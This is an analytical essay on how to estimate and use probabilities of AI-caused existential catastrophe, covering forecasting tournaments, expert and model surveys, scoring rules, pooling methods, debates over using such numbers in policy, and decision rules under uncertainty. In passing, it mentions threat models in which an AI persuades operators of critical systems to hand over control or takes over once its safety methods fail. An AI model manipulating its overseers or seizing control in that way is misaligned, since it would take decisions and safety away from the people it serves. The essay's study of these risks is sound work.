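The institute reported that debate changed few participants' minds, even among the most active. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project it ran next, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain their disagreement.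 The institute traced much of it to broader differences in worldview.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Few included a calculation that an opponent could have checked and corrected, which may be why the arguments had so little effect.

### How the question changes the answer

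The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, which titotal quotes, the institute gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI. The AI median was 600,000 times lower than the first survey's 2%.

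The follow-up changed both the examples and the format of the answer, so it can't show which change had the larger effect. It also doesn't show that the lower answers are better. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of a large asteroid impact adds up to about one in 13 million by 2100. If such an impact would be fatal, a total risk of one in 15 million is too low to cover asteroids alone, before adding wars, pandemics or AI.

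Thinking in percentages can lead people to overestimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his is too high by almost three orders of magnitude.

The institute has prioritized finding better ways to ask about low probabilities. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on that plan, suggests measuring how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and giving more weight to those who do it well. It also suggests comparative judgments, such as whether extinction is more or less likely than an event with a known frequency. These comparisons could expose answers that are impossibly low or high, but they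 would not show where a new risk falls between the known events.

### Newer surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers to ask for a probability dates from 2023 and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without a deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among its 1,321 respondents. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

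In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts about a less extreme event, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median forecasts for two scenarios, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the forecasts with no scenario specified, next to those of four leading AI models:

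| Catastrophe by | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, no scenario | Experts, rapid AI progress | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The experts' forecast for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. So two people who agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be could give quite different estimates if they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

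The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention, since the best model matched superforecasters on the institute's test in July 2026. But that test covers ordinary questions, and models have learned what people write about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI researchers' question. The models share much of their training data, so their answers are far from independent.

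Other recent surveys don't fit in the table because their questions were different. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Such outcomes are presumably much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, to which the institute's panel gave 0.3% by 2030. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that most were not preoccupied with extinction. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name something else as the main worry.

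### What a track record can show

Experts and superforecasters can't always persuade each other, and their past accuracy gives little reason to trust one group over the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had been almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

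The experts did better on AI. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. All four results depended on how fast AI improved in general, so they are closer to a single test, which favors the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favor the experts by 65 to 1. The results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about whether advanced AI would kill people.

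Scoring rules add another difficulty. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the penalties for two forecasts of the same event:

| Rule and forecast | Event doesn't happen | Event happens |
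|---|---|---|
| Brier, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| Brier, one in a million | 10⁻¹² | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic, 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Logarithmic, one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 |

As long as the event doesn't happen, a forecaster pays almost nothing for overestimating it ten-thousandfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make about 10⁸ forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, and about 10¹² on the Brier score.

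The cautious forecaster never gives a probability below ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters therefore differ only on events whose probability is below ε, which make up a share ε of all events. Averaged over all events, the better forecaster's advantage is ε²/4 on the logarithmic score and ε³/3 on the Brier score. Because of luck, the score on a single event has a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores is typically off by √(0.1/N). For this error to be well below the advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and an exact calculation gives about 2×10⁹ and 2×10¹², respectively.

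However, the thought experiment has the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the luck then comes from how their separate sets of events happen to turn out. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical except on events below 1%, and the luck on all the others cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores is only about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed is

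N ≈ 1.645² × variance / advantage²,

which comes to 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score:

| Forecasts needed from each | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2×10⁹ | 2×10¹² |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all on events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Tournaments put the same questions to everyone, so a general habit of overestimating rare events is detectable in principle. A simpler test is to check one forecaster's record. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and those probabilities are correct, there is about a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

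Even with this correction, track records are still a poor way to judge extinction forecasts. Thirty-eight questions are far fewer than a thousand. If the cautious forecaster's lowest probability were one in 10,000, separating the two forecasters on the logarithmic score would take about 108,000 questions about events rarer than that. Someone could also be excellent at forecasting rare events and still be wrong about AI. Few people would believe an accurate election forecaster who announced that aliens will land within a year, to use Narayanan and Kapoor's example. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters and helped organize the tournament, concedes with his co-authors in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that it is unclear how much their methods improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

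Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate forecasts, but the logarithmic rule does not. Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting their mean probability, even though the infinite penalty for giving zero to something that then happens makes the upper end of their range seem safer. For someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. By Howard's rule, that is also the right probability for a single event.

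Judging forecasters only after disasters makes someone who predicts calamity every year look better than a skilled forecaster. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes this as the "forecaster's dilemma", which arises because the public pays attention to forecasts mainly when something extreme has happened, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts that predicted it. The tournament therefore also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But people who want to match others' forecasts can start from a published median, so future estimates might cluster around 0.38% or 3% without new evidence.

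### Pooling the forecasts

Instead of choosing between forecasters, one can combine them. The table applies the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for the AI survey, to three invented panels of five people:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.18% |
| Lowest changed to one in a billion | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
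| Highest changed to 50% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.26% |

The highest estimate has a large effect on the arithmetic mean, and the lowest has a large effect on the geometric mean of odds. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from careless answers but also discards whatever the people at either end know.

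Pooling clearly helps on ordinary questions. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, though the pooled forecasts still did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. Automated forecasters also benefit. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning systems in a fall 2025 competition combined several forecasts. In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on geopolitical questions. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, and then moving the result further from 50% worked better than taking the mean or the median.

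Applying that finding to extinction would be risky. On ordinary questions, the choice of average makes little difference. For forecasts of 20%, 30% and 45%, the three methods give 31.7%, 30% and 30.8%, but in the first panel above, the highest result is about 17 times the lowest. Moving the result away from 50% can also change small probabilities drastically. Doubling the logarithm of the odds turns 60% into 69%, but it turns 0.18% into about one in 300,000. A method tuned on elections and treaties could therefore make a serious risk look negligible, and no set of resolved questions is large enough to show whether such a low estimate is justified.

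Pooling also can't remove errors that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. People who find the idea of extinction absurd may be unlikely to spend months in a tournament about it.

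## When to decline to give a number

If models, track records and pooling all fail to support an estimate, an analyst can decline to give one. People who decline may be making any of four claims:

- The probability has no numerical value.
- It may have one, but nobody has a way to find it.
- The analyst has an estimate but won't publish it, because readers would misuse it.
- Anyone may publish estimates, but governments shouldn't base policy on them.

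A reply to one of these objections can leave the others unanswered. For example, pointing out that people can bet on unique events answers someone who calls such probabilities meaningless, but not someone who thinks a government needs better grounds than a gambler.

### Keynes and Knight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. He thought that some of these relations have no numerical value, and that some can't even be ranked as higher or lower than others. His example is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. There may be no right answer to whether rain is more likely than not, in which case the decision is arbitrary.

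Keynes also discussed a 1911 English court case. A woman had reached the last 50 of about 6,000 entrants in a beauty contest with 12 prizes, but the organizer did not give her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. Keynes doubted that anyone could calculate her chance of winning a prize. Twelve in 50 is 24%, but that figure ignores her looks and the judge's taste. The jury still had to compensate her for losing that chance, and awarded £100.

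The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no large group of similar decisions to count. Knight accepted that the manufacturer will form an estimate and even judge how far to trust it. His main point was that nobody can check such an estimate against a frequency. In places he went further and said that objectively measurable probability does not apply to such decisions at all.

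The philosopher Frank Ramsey answered Keynes in 1926 by defining probability as a degree of belief, which can be measured by the bets a person would accept. Carlsmith's probabilities are of this kind. This definition gives meaning to a probability of human extinction, but it doesn't provide good reasons for choosing one number over another.

### The case against using extinction estimates in policy

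Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong claim in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), where they call estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful". Their essay of the same year, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes the weaker claim that forecasts of extinction risk should not be used in public policy. It does not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, accepts extinction forecasting as research, and allows that companies may find it useful. Its argument has five premises.

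**There is no reference class.** Most risk estimates start from a reference class, which is a group of similar past events. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. Political events are harder to classify. Before 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from ordinary forecasting is one of degree, but they don't say how much similarity is enough.

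One reason to decline to give a number is that there is no theory from which to calculate it. A poker player can calculate the odds of a hand without having seen it before, because the rules are known. Astronomers can partly do the same for asteroids. Forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power, such as Cotra's model, rest on much shakier assumptions. Even a perfect version of her model would give a date for transformative AI, but not the probability that people lose control of it.

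Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters can rely only on their own intuition, and their answers differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor object that stating a number lets a forecaster skip the explanation they would otherwise be expected to give.

**The judgments are probably too high.** Those who argue this say that worried people are more likely to enter the field, and that overestimates are hard to detect from track records, although this is less difficult than they calculated. They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside. They say that people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions, so those people have to defend the estimates.

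They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly would impose a definite loss on everyone who could have used the models, to protect them from a danger that many of them don't believe in.

The last premise, a duty to justify restrictions, is the most important because it explains why even the best available estimate might not be good enough. The other four show that the estimates are poor, but a poor estimate might still be the best guide available.

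Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and consider them likely to increase the risk.

They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on the economy. These events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and the policies that depend on them are usually less drastic. But it is hard to choose a milestone that matters. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, but they thought this definition made the forecast nearly useless for policy.

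### How their position has changed

They repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and added that comparing policies by expected value requires knowing each policy's consequences as well as the probabilities. For AI, people disagree even about whether a given policy would help or harm. Limiting who can have powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might concentrate power and leave society with a single point of failure.

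The essay also introduced a category of "speculative risk", meaning a risk that might turn out to be zero once researchers learn more. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put a catastrophe from misaligned AI in the same category as the asteroid. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that anyone can separate out such risks and give them low priority. The asteroid example partly supports that objection, since astronomers published a probability for YR4 before the question was settled. They could do so because they had a theory of its orbit.

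Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" about AI's social effects. They considered technical progress easier to predict.

By May 2026 they had become more open to some restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but asks for a stronger justification the more of three features a policy has:

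- It acts on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

On this scale, they call chip export controls a modest intervention. They still prefer to invest in resilience, for example by screening synthetic DNA orders and paying people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. One reason is that a single advance that made models cheaper to train could defeat a policy of limiting who has them.

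In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the "normal technology" framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity. He added that he was not worried about AI systems improving themselves. The framework's advice therefore depends on the chance of a discontinuity, which is also disputed. A policymaker who puts that chance at 30% within five years has much less reason to rely on the framework than one who puts it at 1%.

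### What explicit probabilities add

A product manager at Metaculus responded to the 2024 essay by pointing out that it contains vague estimates itself. Words such as "negligible" describe a probability without specifying it. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases, their answers varied widely. Numbers can mislead too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she gave only a 15% chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that description for a figure about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, they might have thought she agreed with them.

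Numbers also show how opinions change. Metaculus opened a question in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its forecasters put the probability at 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. During the same period, one magazine said Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and a broadcaster published an article saying it wouldn't. This is good evidence for using numbers to forecast a war in the near future, when news arrives every day and the answer comes within months, but forecasters of extinction have neither advantage.

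Numbers also let other people check beliefs for consistency. The same reply gives the example of someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid at 1%, but who would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in 1,000 if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk already puts the total risk at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times the person's estimate. Someone who called the catastrophe "very unlikely" and said that an attack would be "concerning" could hold the same inconsistent beliefs without anyone noticing.

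One skeptical reader of the essay estimated the risk of disaster in five steps: AGI is possible this century (95%), people build powerful agents before making them safe becomes easy (65%), the safety methods fail (20%), the AI is able to take over (50%), and no well-behaved AI stops it (15%). The product is 0.93%. The reader then lowered the estimate to about one in 10,000, mostly because they distrusted apocalyptic predictions in general. That distrust reduced the estimate about a hundredfold, as much as all five steps together. An opponent answered several of the steps individually and argued that the list left out other routes to disaster. Neither changed the other's mind, but they could see where they disagreed.

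### Unreliability in both directions

Many readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small or that restrictions would increase it. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of treating doubt as reassurance. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he attributes it to critics who saw that Cotra's model could be wrong and concluded that they had nothing to worry about. The model was wrong, but it erred by predicting transformative AI too late.

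Averaging over a wide range makes the objection stronger. Suppose someone's best estimate of a risk is 1%, and they learn it could easily be ten times too high or too low. If they consider 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely, the mean is 3.7%, so learning that the estimate was unreliable has raised the probability they should use. Now suppose they accept the argument about inflated forecasts and give an 80% chance to 0.1%, 15% to 1% and 5% to 10%. The mean is still 0.73%. A general suspicion of exaggeration can't make a risk negligible unless one is very confident that the high estimates are wrong.

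Narayanan and Kapoor commit this fallacy only in part. They don't infer from the weakness of the estimates that AI is safe, and their preferred policies are meant to help whether or not it is. But they also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. That claim compares the probability of catastrophe under two policies, so it needs the same kind of support that they ask of others. Politicians have made the simpler inference from weak evidence to safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 on the ground that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, though such evidence could hardly exist before the first disaster.

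### Does every refusal hide a number?

Critics also say that a government which refuses to use a probability still acts on one, because it has to either restrict AI or leave it alone. Similarly, the jury in the beauty contest case could not choose a sum without implying a probability, even if the jurors never thought of a percentage. The prizes were three-year stage engagements that paid an average of £4 a week, or £624 in total. If the jury had counted all the pay as gain, an award of £100 would correspond to a 16% chance of winning.

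A choice between two options reveals at most an upper or lower bound on the chooser's probability. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion. By expected value, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above one in 10,000. A government that turns it down acts as if the probability is lower, but that could mean one in 20,000 or one in a trillion. The government might also have no probability in mind, though its refusal would have the same consequences. Keynes wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of a given copper price in twenty years, and that people who have to act behave as if they had done the calculation anyway.

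The charge is weaker against the view that whoever proposes coercion must justify it. A court can acquit a defendant because the prosecution didn't meet the standard of proof, without finding that the defendant is probably innocent. Similarly, a government can reject a ban because its supporters failed to justify it, even if it doesn't believe that the danger is small.

Deciding how high the standard should be can bring probability back into the argument. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. If a missed catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as a needless restriction, the same reasoning supports restriction when the probability of catastrophe is above about one in 1,000.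 Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that unjustified coercion damages the legitimacy of government, and that nobody knows how to quantify that damage. People who fear extinction could answer that they too can reasonably reject a policy that lets companies expose them to that risk. A better estimate would not settle whether the state needs more justification to restrict people than to leave others in danger, because that is a question of political philosophy.

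Their policy advice comes closest to depending on a hidden number where it stops being robust. The 2025 essay sorts resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever happens to AI, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The other includes promoting open releases of AI models, which they say would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. If the benefit in the good case is B and the harm in the bad case is H, the policy has a positive expected value only if the probability of the bad case is below

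B / (B + H).

With H a thousand times B, that is again about one in 1,000. Someone who recommends the policy but doesn't believe the probability is that low needs a different view of the stakes or a reason not to use expected value. Being ready to change course helps less here than elsewhere, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

### A chart in place of a figure

In 2015 an industry analyst had to estimate how large the market for carbon-fiber composites in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by more than three orders of magnitude. The analyst persuaded the firm's managers that no single figure would help anyone make a decision, and said so in the report's introduction. Most of the report was a flowchart of ways the market might develop, with advice on how to respond to each.

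Refusing to publish a number suited this problem because clients had ten years to watch what happened, and a supplier could wait for one event, such as a large carmaker adopting the material, before investing. The same analyst thought Cotra's forecast would have been useful as a private exercise, but that it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats.

The chart would have been less useful to a client who had to choose the size of a factory that year. For such a client, even a thousandfold range can be worth printing. If the estimated market ranged from $10 million to $10 billion, a small toolmaker who needed only $5 million could go ahead, while a manufacturer who needed $1 billion would know that the evidence didn't settle the matter. An analyst who omits the range because it is too wide for most readers also keeps it from the few who could use it to decide.

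### Choosing the form of the answer

The best form depends on the grounds for the estimate and on the decision:

| Situation | What to give |
|---|---|
| Similar cases or a tested theory exist, and estimates roughly agree | A single number with its margin of error |
| Estimates differ widely, but the same choice is best across the range | The range, and the value at which the choice would change |
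| The best choice varies across the range, and the decision can wait | Possible paths, with the events that should trigger each response |
| The best choice varies across the range, and someone must decide now | A distribution, with results for other reasonable assumptions |
| People disagree about what the event is | A definition first, and no number until there is one |

A rough number can also be justified when every input is familiar. One blogger estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States by assuming that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that a sale takes two hours, and that a dealership has ten salespeople who each spend 2,000 hours a year on sales. This gives 6,000, but the actual number is about 60,000. If five inputs are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of 4.7, so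 a tenfold error is large but not astonishing. The error can't be estimated this way when nobody knows whether an input is off by a factor of two or a million, or whether it belongs in the calculation at all. This was Yudkowsky's complaint about biological anchors.

A government has a duty to justify coercion, so before it bans something, it should be able to show that the ban makes sense on estimates its opponents could accept, or explain why it is overriding them. A distribution built from personal judgments may still be enough for a charity choosing between grants or a ministry deciding what to research.

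### What to report

A forecaster who reports a wide range should define the event, give a deadline, and say what the estimate assumes people will do about the danger. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilization is lower if we assume people would deflect it, and a government that saw only the lower figure might cut the budget for deflection. With AI, it is hard even to define a case in which nobody takes precautions, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building products. A forecaster should therefore state how much safety work the estimate assumes.

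The report should also explain where the limits of the range come from, how much probability lies outside them, and whether any central figure is a mean or a median. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how officials use intelligence estimates, suggest also disclosing how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their reasoning as well. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this, and think governments should ignore surveys that report only totals.

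For the event that has not happened in 80 years, a short report could read: "The record makes yearly rates above one in 27 unlikely, but can't distinguish between rates far below one in 1,000. The chance of the event in the next century is 5%, 19% or 55%, depending on the prior. A precaution worth taking at a 2% chance is justified under all three priors. Whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 30% depends on the prior, and another decade without the event would barely change that."

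An analyst who declines to give a number should say which kind of refusal it is and what they tried first. They should also avoid words such as "negligible" and "remote", because readers will turn them into numbers of their own. If the analyst thinks the risk is below some level, such as one in 10,000, they should say so and give their reasons, because that is also an estimate.

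## Choosing an action under each treatment

The methods described so far can lead to opposite decisions in the same situation. Suppose a government can pay $1 million to halve the probability p of a $1 billion loss. This prevents an expected loss of $500 million times p, so it is worth doing if p is above one in 500. Informed estimates of p range from one in a million to one in ten.

### Acting on a distribution

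Under a log-uniform prior over this range, the mean of p is 0.87% and the measure's expected benefit is $4.3 million, so the government should take it. The median is only 0.03%, and a government that used it as a best guess would expect a benefit of $160,000 and turn the measure down. Howard's rule for single events supports using the mean. Officials may still find the advice hard to defend, because only 34% of the credence lies above 0.2%. They would be paying for a measure that p is probably too low to justify, because the benefit would be so large if p were high.

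Values between 1% and 10% have a fifth of the credence but contribute 90% of the mean. If the analyst lowers the upper limit from 10% to 1%, the expected benefit falls to $540,000 and the advice reverses. The advice changes at an upper limit of about 2%. The lower limit matters far less. With the upper limit at 10%, the government should still act even if the analyst lowers the lower limit from one in a million to 10⁻²². People who disagree about this measure should therefore argue about whether p could plausibly be several percent, rather than how tiny it might be.

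### What it is worth to find out

The government could also study the danger before deciding. The value of information is the expected gain from learning p first. Without a study the government would take the measure, so learning p helps only if p is below 0.2%, which has a 66% chance. In those cases it would skip the measure, saving $1 million and giving up a benefit that averages $130,000, for an average net gain of $870,000. Learning p exactly is therefore worth 66% of $870,000, or about $0.57 million, and no study of p is worth more than that.

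A crude study can be almost as useful. One that showed only whether p was above or below 0.1% would be worth $0.56 million, because knowing more would rarely change the government's choice. With the upper limit at 1%, exact knowledge is worth $0.26 million, this time because it might show that a measure the government would otherwise reject is worth taking. The value of exact knowledge peaks at $0.67 million when the upper limit is about 2% and the two options are equally good. It is zero for an analyst who uses a point estimate, because that analyst treats p as already known.

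These figures hold only if the government gives up nothing by waiting. Suppose the loss is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. Waiting a year for a free and exact answer then gives up a tenth of the measure's benefit, but still leaves the government about $150,000 better off than acting at once. If the period is five years instead, waiting a year gives up a fifth of the benefit and leaves the government about $280,000 worse off.

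### Sets of probabilities

All of this depends on a prior that some people would refuse to adopt. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example that helps explain their reluctance. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Any exact figure, such as 54%, seems arbitrary. Many philosophers would say that your belief should be an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities, such as the range from 10% to 80%, instead of a single one.

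For the government, the set might contain every value of p from one in a million to one in ten, with no weights on them. Under the standard assumption described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, new evidence updates each probability function in the set separately. A function that puts all its probability on a single value, such as 1%, never changes, so new evidence can't change this set, which is made up of such functions. An analyst who expects more evidence should instead use a set of spread-out priors, such as log-uniform ones with upper limits from 1% to 10%. Their means run from 0.11% to 0.87%, on both sides of the 0.2% threshold, so the set still doesn't settle the decision.

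Someone who uses a set of probabilities needs a rule for choosing an action. Permissive rules, such as one that Elga attributes to the philosopher Isaac Levi, allow any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, sometimes with further conditions. Here, such a rule would allow the government either to act or not.

A stricter rule, maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Both of the government's options do worst at the highest p. If that is 10%, the government expects to lose $100 million if it does nothing and $51 million, including the cost of the measure, if it acts. If it is 1%, the figures are $10 million and $6 million, so maximin favors acting in both cases.

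*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave this rule a mathematical foundation. It starts from Ellsberg's urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls (A) and one with an unknown mix (B). People who can win $100 by naming the color of a drawn ball often don't care which color they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits these choices, because preferring A for both colors implies that red and black each have a probability below one half in B, and the two must add up to one. The rule can explain the choices by using a range of probabilities. If the share of black balls in B could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected value of a bet on either color is $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

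Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if applying maximin to some set of priors. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive. The first is that a person who prefers one option to another still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed payoff. The second is that a person who is indifferent between two options never thinks a mixture of them is worse. For example, someone who splits the stake on urn B between red and black is sure of $50, and may prefer that to either bet alone. The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but it doesn't determine which priors should be in the set, so a cautious official and a reckless one could both satisfy the conditions.

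### Minimizing regret

Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish their rule from minimax regret, which they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option at the true value of p. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the government acts and p is one in a million, its regret is almost $1 million, since it has wasted nearly all the money it spent. If it doesn't act and p is 10%, its regret is the $49 million net benefit it gave up. With an upper limit of 1%, the largest regret from not acting falls to $4 million, which is still more than the regret from acting, so minimax regret also favors acting in both cases.

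Neither rule uses a prior, but in this decision each gives the same advice as a particular value of p. For maximin, that value is the upper limit. For minimax regret, it is the midpoint between the limits on a linear scale, which is 5% when the upper limit is 10%. This midpoint is also the mean of a uniform prior, which strongly favors high values, so someone who chooses minimax regret because no prior seems justified will act as if they held that prior.

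The two rules do not always favor precaution. Suppose the measure could itself cause the $1 billion loss, with a best estimate of 0.1% for that chance, but nobody can rule out 6%. On the best estimate, the expected harm is $1 million, and with p's upper limit at 10%, the measure still has a net benefit of $2.3 million. But its worst case is a loss of $111 million, compared with $100 million for doing nothing, so maximin rejects it. Minimax regret does too. When people fear disaster from both action and inaction, the choice under these rules depends on the upper limits set for the two risks.

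### Leaving out the number

If the government refuses to use any probability, its choice depends on who bears the burden of proof. If supporters of the measure must show with 95% confidence that p is above 0.2%, they fail, because even under the log-uniform prior the chance of this is only 34%, and the government does not act. If the people whose activity creates the danger must instead show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.2%, they can reach only 66%, so the government acts on the same evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible also works as a burden of proof. This measure would meet that standard only if it had side benefits worth about $1 million.

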